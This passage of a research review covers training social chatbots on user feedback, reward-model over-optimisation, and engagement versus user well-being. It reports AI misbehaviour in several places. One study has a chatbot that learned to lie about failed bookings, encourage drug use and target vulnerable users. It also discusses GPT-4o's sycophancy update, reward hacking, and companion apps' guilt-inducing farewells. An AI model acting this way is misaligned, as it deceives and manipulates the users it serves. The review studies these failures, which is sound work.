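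Researchers disagree about how useful such comments are for training. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the later user messages. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare.

Praise was also sometimes a poor training signal. In LMSYS, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average, and many were attempts to make the model break its safety rules. Users praised the model when it complied. A chatbot trained on these conversations to earn praise would learn to comply with such requests more often.

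Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini write a new reply to the user's original message, with or without access to the complaint, then trained two smaller models to imitate these replies. Using the complaints improved scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, in three of four comparisons, but lowered them in all four on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests. In the worst case, the score fell from 51.7 to 31.8.

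One possible reason is that WildBench's requests already state clearly what the user wants. Training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, which can make it follow clear instructions less closely. Some of the noise may also have come from using a language model to find the feedback. In the researchers' tests on full conversations, it caught only 36 percent of the messages that people had marked as feedback.

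In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) got better results with WildChat. They classified about 27 percent of user messages as new attempts with feedback. A language model rewrote the reply the user complained about, and the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the new version. They also gave the trained model a summary of each user's tastes, based on that user's past conversations.

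A language model then compared each model's replies with ChatGPT's original ones. The untrained model won 32.5 percent of comparisons. Training on rewrites made without the user's feedback raised this to 46.3 percent, and using the feedback raised it to 52.0 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from training on rewrites, and the feedback added about 6 points. Ten people also compared the feedback-trained model with the untrained one and preferred the feedback-trained model 72.6 percent of the time.

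These gains depended heavily on filtering. Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. Without this filtering, the gain in the comparisons with ChatGPT fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. These results support Liu and colleagues' view that raw feedback is noisy, and show that a good filter can make it useful. But the filter may discard a change that the user wanted if the reward model gives it a low score.

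Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) defend user feedback more directly in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They argue that the usual tests undervalue feedback because language models often fail to notice when it has fixed a problem. In one experiment, they planted errors in good answers, such as swapped cause and effect, and asked two models to improve the answers with and without feedback. In another, they used real complaints from public conversations.

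The last column of the table shows how often a language model judge preferred the reply written with feedback, counting only cases where that reply fixed the problem and the other did not. The judge could also call a tie.

| Problem and model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted error, Qwen3-8B | 43% | 78% | 81% |
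| Real complaint, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaint, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The results for planted errors are strong evidence that feedback helps and that judges can miss the improvement. The results for real complaints are weaker evidence, because another language model classified whether each reply had fixed the problem, and its classifications agreed poorly with people's (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors). This model was also given the user's complaint, whereas the judge was given only the original question. The judge may have preferred a reply that suited the question better but did not address what this user wanted.

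Liu and colleagues had seen a similar effect. A reward model given the complaint scored the reply written with feedback above the one written without it 48 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent when it was given only the original message. Their WildBench results also relied on a language model as judge, so they may underestimate the value of feedback. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether feedback improves a single reply. They did not train a chatbot on the improved replies, and a chatbot trained that way could still generalise wrongly from them.

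The difference between one user's taste and everyone's matters especially for social chatbots. Don-Yehiya and colleagues excluded just over half of users' complaints, keeping only those that should apply to anyone asking the same question. In social conversation, a complaint such as "stop calling me buddy" may be useful because it applies to one person. The WildChat users also wanted something other than a companion, since 85 percent of those Jin and colleagues analysed preferred a serious, formal tone and only 5 percent preferred a casual, funny one.

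A team building a social chatbot should collect feedback from its own users and separate personal requests from general faults. The team could store the personal requests as instructions for that user's later conversations, and train the chatbot only on complaints that many users share. To check a correction, it could show the old and new replies to the user who complained and ask which is better.

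## Testing the trained chatbot and detecting over-optimisation

A chatbot trained on a reward model will almost always score well on that model, so a high score is weak evidence that people will like it. Training favours good replies, but it also favours replies whose scores are too high by mistake. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a simple case in which each score is the reply's true quality plus an unrelated random error, and both follow a bell curve. If training raises the average score by *s*, the expected gain in true quality is

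$$s\times\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality}+\text{variance of error}}$$

When the two variances are equal, only half of the predicted improvement is real.

Good accuracy on stored preference pairs does not rule out over-optimisation, because nobody picked those replies for their high scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models of each size on the same human preferences between an assistant's replies. Models of the same size differed only in the random seeds for pretraining (the initial training on general text) and fine-tuning. Their accuracy on unseen pairs was almost identical, averaging 67 to 69 percent depending on size. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 replies, they chose different ones more than half the time.

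More accurate reward models do not always produce better chatbots. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that reason in words before giving a verdict. They did better on validation tasks than reward models that answered directly, but this advantage shrank, and often reversed, when researchers used the two types to train policies.

### Tests that are more independent

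| Test | Why it is more independent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blind comparison by new raters | The raters supplied no training labels and do not know which chatbot wrote which reply | What the chatbot's actual users enjoy |
| Live conversations | The chatbot has to continue from its own earlier replies | Rare faults, because conversations are expensive to collect |
| A separately trained reward model | It can have different labels and a different base model | Errors that both sets of labels share |
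| An A/B test | It measures what users do | Why their behaviour changed |

In Meta's pre-launch tests, a reward model scored new chatbot versions above their predecessors more often than people did. Nie and colleagues had annotators chat with versions 2 to 7 and compare each with the version before it. The annotators preferred the newer version 50.2 to 52.5 percent of the time, while the reward model scored it higher 53.6 to 57.6 percent of the time.

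These small differences add up across versions. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the results for successive versions imply that version 7 would beat version 2 in about 56 percent of human comparisons but 80 percent of the reward model's. Comparisons with GPT-4o support the lower figure. The chatbot's win rate against GPT-4o rose from 38.5 percent for version 2 to 46.2 percent for version 7, which implies that version 7 would beat version 2 about 58 percent of the time.

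Noise in the annotators' choices explains part of the gap. If they picked the worse reply a quarter of the time, a true win rate of 57 percent would be measured as 53 or 54 percent. The measured average was only 51 percent, so the reward model probably overestimated the progress. Gains this small are hard to detect, since distinguishing a 52 percent win rate from an even split takes about 4,900 comparisons.

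A second reward model is cheaper, but it may share the first one's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found that when one reward model picked the reply it scored highest, reward models from the same pretraining run also tended to score that reply too high. A team should therefore build its test model on a different language model and train it on labels from different people.

### Engagement breadth and depth

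For an A/B test, Meta typically gives the new version to a random 10 percent of users and the current version to another 10 percent, then compares the two groups over seven days. Nie and colleagues report two measures. Engagement breadth is the share of days on which a user engages, averaged over everyone in the group, including people who never engage. Engagement depth is the total amount of engagement, such as messages sent, divided by the number of users who engaged at least once:

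$$\text{breadth}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{active days of user }i}{\text{days in the test}}\qquad \text{depth}=\frac{\text{total engagement}}{\text{number of active users}}$$

Depth can be misleading because a new version can change who counts as active. Suppose each group has 100 users. In the old group, 50 users send 10 messages each. In the new group, 50 users also send 10 messages each, and the new version attracts 10 others who send 4 each.

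| | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users | 50 | 60 | +20% |
| Total messages | 500 | 540 | +8% |
| Messages per active user (depth) | 10 | 9 | −10% |
| Messages per assigned user | 5 | 5.4 | +8% |

Depth falls by 10 percent even though nobody sends fewer messages. The reverse is more dangerous, because a version that drove away those 10 light users would raise depth by 11 percent while losing 7 percent of all messages. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) makes the same point about revenue per user, which can rise when a bad change leaves only the most active customers.

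*Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests* (2024) found this problem in data from 153 tests at two short-video platforms. Ratios such as likes per play often moved significantly in the wrong direction, judged by the company's main long-term measure. Breadth does not have this flaw, because its denominator is everyone in the group. A team should also report messages per assigned user, which has the same fixed denominator.

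Counting only some conversations can also distort a test. Harrison, Rajasekaran and Walker (2023), in *A Transformer-based Response Evaluator for Open-Domain Spoken Conversation*, compared two ways for an Alexa Prize chatbot to choose among candidate replies. With a trained ranker instead of hand-written rules, the average rating rose from 3.64 to 3.77 and the average conversation length rose from 15 to 25 turns. But for the version with the ranker, they counted only conversations in which the ranker had made at least one choice, which favours long conversations.

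The analysis included 3,502 conversations with the old version and 2,856 with the new one. If the experiment split users evenly, about 650 conversations with the new version are missing. If each of these had lasted five turns, including them would lower the new version's average to 21 turns, still well above the old version's 15. The rating gain is less certain, because it would disappear if the missing conversations had averaged 3.1 stars.

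### Results of Meta's eight public releases

The table shows the A/B results for every version after Meta's public launch, with approximate 95 percent margins of error. The last two columns show how often the pointwise reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the previous version's, on messages from public users and on messages from internal testing.

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Reward model win rate, user traffic | Reward model win rate, internal traffic |
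|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% (±1.3) | +3.5% (±4.4) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% (±1.0) | +1.4% (±4.5) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% (±1.2) | +3.8% (±3.5) | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% (±1.0) | +18.2% (±2.5) | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% (±0.4) | −2.9% (±2.7) | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% (±0.6) | +19.4% (±2.3) | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% (±2.4) | +11.2% (±3.9) | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% (±0.5) | +5.0% (±1.0) | 55.7% | 50.3% |

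Seven of the eight versions improved breadth and seven improved depth, but only six improved both, because version 8 lost a little breadth and version 12 lost depth. Nie and colleagues write that seven improved both. For each measure, five of the gains were statistically significant.

These are still strong results, with gains of up to 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth, but not all of the gains came from training on ratings. Version 9's whole gain came from introducing images on request, which raised breadth by 1.7 percent over a text-only version. Version 10 began sending images unprompted, which Nie and colleagues call the main reason for its improvement. Seven days is also too short to tell whether users simply enjoyed something new.

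### The failure of version 12

Meta released version 12 on 25 November 2024. On user traffic, the reward model scored version 12's replies higher than version 11's in 70.7 percent of comparisons, the highest rate of any release. On internal traffic, the rate was 43.7 percent, the lowest of any release. In the A/B test, breadth did not change and depth fell by 2.9 percent.

Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had overfitted the chatbot to the user conversations used to train the reward model, pushing it towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably. Meta's pairwise reward model did not detect the problem. It scored version 12 higher on 66.8 percent of user messages, the highest rate among the four versions compared. This failure is unsurprising because both reward models were built from the same language model and similar annotations.

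The cause of version 12's failure remains uncertain. Nie and colleagues cite it as a reason not to use predictions of user behaviour as direct rewards. If they trained version 12 on such predictions, the kind of reward may have mattered more than the amount of optimisation. They also link the failure to emojis, but the paper is inconsistent about how often the chatbot used them. The main text describes a sharp rise in versions 11 and 12, while the appendix reports emojis in about 16 and 17 percent of their replies, down from 20 percent in version 10. Even if emoji use did rise, version 11 still performed very well.

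After this failure, the team decided to keep the reward model's win rate below 65 percent, and ideally at 60 percent. One failure is very little evidence for such a precise limit. Even if win rates had nothing to do with success, the one failed version would have had a one-in-eight chance of having the highest rate.

The successful releases are evidence against the limit. Versions 11 and 14 had win rates of 66.5 and 68.1 percent on user traffic, both above the limit, and they had the two largest gains in breadth. Version 14's rate also contradicts Nie and colleagues' statement that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit. Among the seven versions other than 12, win rates on user traffic were very strongly correlated with gains in breadth (a rank correlation of 0.93).

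A 65 percent win rate also takes only a small amount of optimisation. If a chatbot writes *N* candidate replies and sends the one the reward model scores highest, that reply will outscore a single ordinary reply in *N*/(*N* + 1) of cases. Choosing between two candidates gives 67 percent, which already exceeds the limit. Irvine and colleagues chose among four, which gives 80 percent, and their users talked for longer and came back more often.

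The gap between user and internal traffic is a more distinctive warning, since it was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other release. A threshold for that gap would also be based on one failure, but a large gap at least shows that an improvement did not carry over to other conversations. A team could treat a high win rate and a large gap as reasons to run a blind human comparison before release, but not as proof of failure.

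### How true reward rises and falls

In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured over-optimisation systematically. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and scored the replies with the gold model.

The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they fitted these curves:

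$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Here *R* is the gain in true reward, α sets how much optimisation helps at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel the benefit. The best-of-*N* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β).

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that α = 1, β = 0.3, and the proxy's predicted gain equals *d*.

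| Candidate replies | KL divergence | Predicted gain (*d*) | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The true gain peaks at 43 candidates. With 1,000, the proxy predicts three times the gain it predicts with four, but the replies are hardly better than with four. The curve is nearly flat around its peak, so stopping early sacrifices little of the gain. At half the peak distance, the true gain is three quarters of its maximum, whatever the values of α and β.

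One of Gao and colleagues' questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidate answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest. With 100, it scored a remark about a tornado much higher than "A sponge", but the gold model scored the remark much lower than "A sponge".

Random errors alone would slow the rise in true reward but not reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to replies unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better within the usual range of lengths, so the proxy learns to give them higher scores and continues to do so after answers have become tediously long.

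*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* chose its best-of-*N* formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and the formula then predicted the results well for up to 60,000. But for the same improvement, reinforcement learning moves a policy much further from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, so a safe distance for one method does not apply to the other. The experiments also leave out any difference between what labellers choose and what people want, because they treat the gold model's score as the truth.

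### What later work has revised

The 2022 curves left open how the safe distance depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\;K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and *K* is the allowed KL divergence. At first, moving further from the starting model helps. Once *K* reaches roughly ln *M*, the labels contain too little information to support more improvement, and further optimisation risks exploiting errors.

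Peak gains therefore grow slowly as labels are added. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of ln *M* by 11 percent. Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 99 percent of the variation in the peak gains of their smallest proxy, compared with 80 percent for a formula in which gains grow with the square root of *M*. A formula using ln *M* without the square root fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form.

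The theory assumes that researchers choose the comparisons in advance. Meta instead collects new labels on its latest chatbot's replies, which may make each label more informative. Aouad and colleagues have not tested the law with human labels or by training a policy. They only reselected or reweighted replies from a fixed model.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes this rise and fall as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

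### Emojis that the reward model could not see

A chatbot's style can also drift for reasons other than the reward model's scoring, so hiding a feature from the reward model is not enough to control that feature. In Meta's emoji experiment, the chatbot's emoji use more than doubled during training even though emojis were removed from the reward model's input. Nie and colleagues attribute this to copying from earlier turns, but the chatbot could already copy before training, so something in training must have made it copy more. Repeating the experiment with emojis also removed from the stored conversations would show how much of the increase depends on copying.

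### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. A team can save copies of the chatbot during training, have new raters compare them with the starting model, and keep the best. The team cannot rely on the reward model's score to choose the copy, because the score may keep rising after the chatbot's quality has peaked. Early stopping does not correct the reward model's errors, so it limits their effect but does not raise the best achievable quality.

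A KL penalty may do little more than early stopping does. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty made the policy stop moving away from the starting model sooner, but true reward at any given distance from that model was about the same with or without it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The penalty can also fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Suppose the original model produces a certain string of gibberish one time in a billion, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 10,000. A policy that produces the string 1 percent of the time gains 100 points of average reward, but its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.15. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when such extreme errors are common enough, a policy can earn unlimited reward without being any more useful than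 the original. The reward models they tested did not seem to have such errors, so this is more a risk to check for than an explanation of ordinary failures.

Using several reward models helps if their errors differ. Eisenstein and colleagues combined five models in various ways, such as taking the median score or lowering the average when the models disagreed. The combinations worked better than single models, especially when each model was pretrained separately, which is expensive. But they could not correct errors that all the models shared. For example, assistants trained for helpfulness still overused formulaic answer formats. Similarly, if several reward models all learned from heart reactions from Meta AI users, combining them would probably still reward "bye".

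Tracking style can reveal shared errors like these. Meta compares length, formatting, emojis and stock phrases in preferred and rejected replies, and checks the chatbot's output after each stage of training. Because both users and reward models tend to favour long answers, a team can also adjust for length when judging progress, a common practice according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025). Tracking covers only the features that somebody thought to measure, so it could miss a chatbot becoming more flattering if the length of its replies and its use of emojis stayed the same.

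Fresh labels address the cause most directly, because they train the reward model on people's ratings of the chatbot's new replies. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of labelling, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model instead of people to provide the labels. In the first round, true reward collapsed when the policy moved too far from its starting point. Later rounds avoided this collapse, but improvements levelled off after about three rounds and some over-optimisation remained.

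Keeping all the old labels and restarting the policy from its original version each round gave the best results. Policies that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover. Meta does both, adding new labels to the old ones and starting each version from Llama 3.1. Wolf and colleagues used a chatbot with only 410 million parameters, so the number of useful rounds may differ for larger models.

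A team with a limited budget should spend first on fresh labels and blind comparisons, because new human judgements can show where the reward model is wrong, while the other remedies mostly limit how far a chatbot can exploit its errors.

### Warning signs and responses

| Warning sign | Possible cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model's score rises but new raters see no improvement | Over-optimisation | Return to the last version that raters preferred, then label its replies and retrain the reward model |
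| The win rate is high on one set of conversations and low on another | Overfitting to the first set | Have people compare replies from both sets, and train on more varied conversations |
| The win rate against the previous version exceeds 65 percent | Over-optimisation or a real improvement | Run a blind comparison before release |
| Two reward models increasingly disagree | Replies unlike those in their training data | Have people label the replies with the largest disagreements |
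| A few replies have extremely high scores | Large errors in the reward model | Read those replies, correct their labels and cap extreme scores |
| Emojis, stock phrases, farewells or length keep increasing | A bias in the labels, or copying from earlier turns | Check the preference pairs and clean the stored conversations |
| Depth rises while the number of active users falls | Light users are leaving | Judge the version by breadth and messages per assigned user |

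## Whether a more engaging chatbot serves its users better

Fresh labels and independent tests can keep a chatbot's predicted score in line with what people say they like, but they don't show whether people are better off with a chatbot they like more.

### Enjoyment, use and endorsement

Developers could reward a chatbot for users' enjoyment in the moment, for their continued use, or for what they endorse when they look back. Ratings and heart reactions mostly measure enjoyment, while conversation length and return visits measure use. Endorsement is harder to measure because developers have to contact users again after the conversation.

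The conversations users enjoy are often the ones that bring them back and that they later consider worthwhile. A rower with blisters might get good advice about grip, enjoy the chat, return a week later to ask about stretching, and still think the first conversation was worthwhile. But suppose the rower wants to quit a steady job to sell rowing gloves and asks what the chatbot thinks. An enthusiastic reply would please the rower and lead to an hour of happy planning. Asking how many gloves the rower has sold so far might end the chat and get a thumbs-down, yet a year later the rower might be grateful for the question.

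Even a perfect predictor of ratings would not close this gap, because the rower would rate the enthusiastic reply higher and the predictor would score it higher too. Reward models often fail because they mispredict people's judgements, but here the prediction is correct and the developers have chosen the wrong thing to predict.

People can also use a chatbot often without enjoying it much. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) applies a distinction from addiction research between liking an experience and wanting to repeat it. Liking and wanting usually rise and fall together, but people sometimes keep wanting something they like less and less.

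### The case for optimising engagement

The simplest argument for engagement is that people return to what they value. Nobody has to use a social chatbot, so someone who comes back every day for a month presumably gets something out of it. But habit and loneliness also bring people back. Defenders can reply that liking and wanting agree for most people, with some evidence from a four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which the two rose or fell together for 63 percent of participants. Another 14 percent came to like the chatbot more without wanting it more, and 23 percent wanted it more while liking it less. The researchers measured wanting by how sad people felt when conversations ended, so this is only indirect evidence about return visits. It suggests that returning is a fair sign of value for most users but a misleading one for a sizeable minority.

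Developers also argue that users know their own interests better than paid raters do. Han and colleagues, who trained Meta AI using users' heart reactions, write that the true objective is to "deliver utility, delight, and trust" to users, not to satisfy an annotator. But a heart is a quick reaction, and the user may lack important facts, such as whether the chatbot's advice will work. Han and colleagues acknowledge that hearts are only a practical proxy for satisfaction. Annotators, for their part, often misjudge what a user enjoyed. That is a good reason to keep asking users, but with questions that make them reflect, rather than training on their first reactions.

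Finally, a chatbot needs to be interesting enough to use, because people stop using a dull one and it then helps nobody. That doesn't mean more engagement is always better. Nie and colleagues have no objective benchmark for social conversation and define their goal as raising engagement breadth and depth. They describe Meta's social chats as centred on entertainment, social connection and well-being, but they measure progress by engagement, safety and how well the chatbot stays in character.

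A chatbot's warmth can itself help users. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, had 1,381 people chat for 15 minutes with one of three chatbots built on GPT-4. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points on a 100-point scale with a caring companion and by 2.1 points with a formal assistant. Loneliness did not fall with a chatbot that could only do arithmetic, unit conversions and grammar. A chatbot can therefore be too cold to comfort people, but the experiment did not test whether training a chatbot to maximise use would make it more comforting.

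### Training on feedback from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot might learn from users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate the users and their feedback.

1. The chatbot talked to the simulated users, who gave feedback on its replies.
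2. The researchers kept the conversations with the best and worst feedback.
3. They trained the chatbot to make replies like the best ones more likely and replies like the worst ones less likely. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only a good or bad label for each example, such as a thumbs-up, and no preference pairs.

They repeated this until the feedback stopped improving. The table shows what the chatbot learned in four settings.

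| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for something harmful that the user wanted to do | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a trip or a table | Hearing that the booking had worked, when the booking tool had failed | To lie about the booking, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky choice | The experience of taking the risk | To leave out the dangers, so that more users took it |
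| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, a chef who had survived an overdose was thinking of taking heroin before a food critic's visit, and the trained chatbot called it a great idea.

Most people would not reward such a reply, so the researchers ran a version in which only 2 percent of users did, and gave the chatbot notes about each user's history and character. It learned to encourage harm among the 2 percent and behaved well with everyone else. In one example, the researchers gave it the same message from two versions of a man who had shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. The chatbot offered to help the "independent" version explore the causes of his stress. It told the "gullible" version that his staff and family were to blame and that his wife should be more submissive.

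The safeguards had mixed results. Adding safety examples hardly reduced the harm, even when they made up 75 percent of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), so a developer who relied on those tests would have been falsely reassured. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and learned to discourage users instead. It told one user who wanted a film festival pass that reading so many subtitles could be tiring.

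The users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harmful replies, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would do so. The notes also made vulnerable users easy to identify. In follow-up tests, where half the users were vulnerable, the chatbot could identify them from subtler cues but sometimes made more mistakes. Real users might also discover a false booking and complain. The targeting is the result most likely to carry over to real chatbots, because any training that rewards approval favours giving different users different replies if that earns more approval.

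Training on ratings from paid annotators gives users some protection. The chatbot usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that win high ratings from annotators in general.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder form of this problem soon reached real users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that caused GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. About 500 million people a week used ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

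The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also thought the thumbs data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Since OpenAI made several changes at once, the episode does not show how much the thumbs data contributed.

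The results of OpenAI's automated tests mostly looked good before release, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI later said this was the wrong decision.

The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

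The A/B test was a weak check because OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the training reward. If users rate flattery highly in training, they will probably do the same in the test.

### What trials with people have found

Short conversations with a chatbot can relieve loneliness. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, each person spent 15 minutes on one activity. Average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among those who talked to an AI companion and from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who talked to another person. It rose from 41.2 to 46.1 among those who did nothing. Each of these groups had only 46 to 58 people after the researchers excluded about half of their recruits, mostly for wrongly answering a question about the procedure. Including those people gave similar results.

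The relief may not last until the next chat. The same researchers had 314 people talk to a companion every day for a week, and loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points during each chat. A control group of 362 people who only reported their loneliness also became less lonely over the week. The companion's users averaged 36.6 before their chats, while the control group averaged 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on the second, third and fifth days. The users therefore seem to have been about as lonely as the control group when they started their next chat.

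In a longer trial, researchers at OpenAI and MIT asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to different kinds of topic. People used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text.

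For the same amount of use, people using either voice ended the trial slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those using text. But developers also need to know whether an engaging voice harms people by getting them to talk to the chatbot for longer, and this comparison excludes any such harm because it holds use constant.

People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end of the month, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after Fang and colleagues accounted for each person's starting levels. The participants chose how long to talk, so growing loneliness may have caused the extra use. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but every participant used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain the change.

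Cause and effect are also hard to tell apart in survey evidence. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with chatbots to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. But among people who kept using chatbots, neither of its two measures of companionship significantly predicted later well-being.

### A trial of relationship-seeking chatbots

Kirk and colleagues, from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, varied the chatbot's behaviour more precisely. They adjusted the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B to make five versions, from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and shared details of invented lives. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version to chat with for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the relationship-seeking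 versions with the relationship-avoiding ones.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| How helpful it was, over the month | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
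| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

The relationship-seeking versions lost more than half of their advantage in engagement within a month, as people tired of them slightly and came to like the others more. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers usually train on overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behaviour later. But the advantage did not reverse, so ratings from the last day would still have favoured the relationship-seeking versions.

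The margins of error for both health measures are about 0.05 standard deviations, so a month of warmer conversation probably made little difference to the average person's health. The researchers also estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person would come to want the chatbot more while liking it less. That estimate is less certain because it depends on trends in individuals' ratings and was only just significant in a one-sided test.

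The most appealing version was moderately relationship-seeking, and it also produced the most attachment. A developer who optimised only for appeal could therefore end up with the version that people find hardest to give up.

### Conversations that continue after goodbye

A chatbot can keep people talking without pleasing them. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o hold short chats with six companion apps and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. They counted replies meant to keep the user from leaving, for example through guilt or by hinting at something the user would miss. Such replies made up 59 percent of the total from PolyBuzz, 57 percent from Talkie, 31 percent from Replika, 26.5 percent from Character.ai and 13.5 percent from Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, produced none. The paper's headline figure of 37 percent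 excludes Flourish. With Flourish included, the rate is 31 percent of 1,200 replies.

The audit cannot show that engagement training caused these replies. Chai's developers have published a method for choosing replies that keep users talking, yet only Flourish had a lower rate than Chai.

The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. On average, people who received an ordinary farewell stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. When the chatbot said it had one more thing to say before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages.

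Curiosity explained much of the response to the "one more thing" message, and anger explained some of the extra messages after every manipulative farewell. Enjoyment did not explain the difference. In 75 percent of 250 conversations that continued after such farewells, the user repeated that they were leaving. In another experiment, these farewells made people more likely to say they would stop using the app. A developer who looked only at the number of messages sent would miss this effect.

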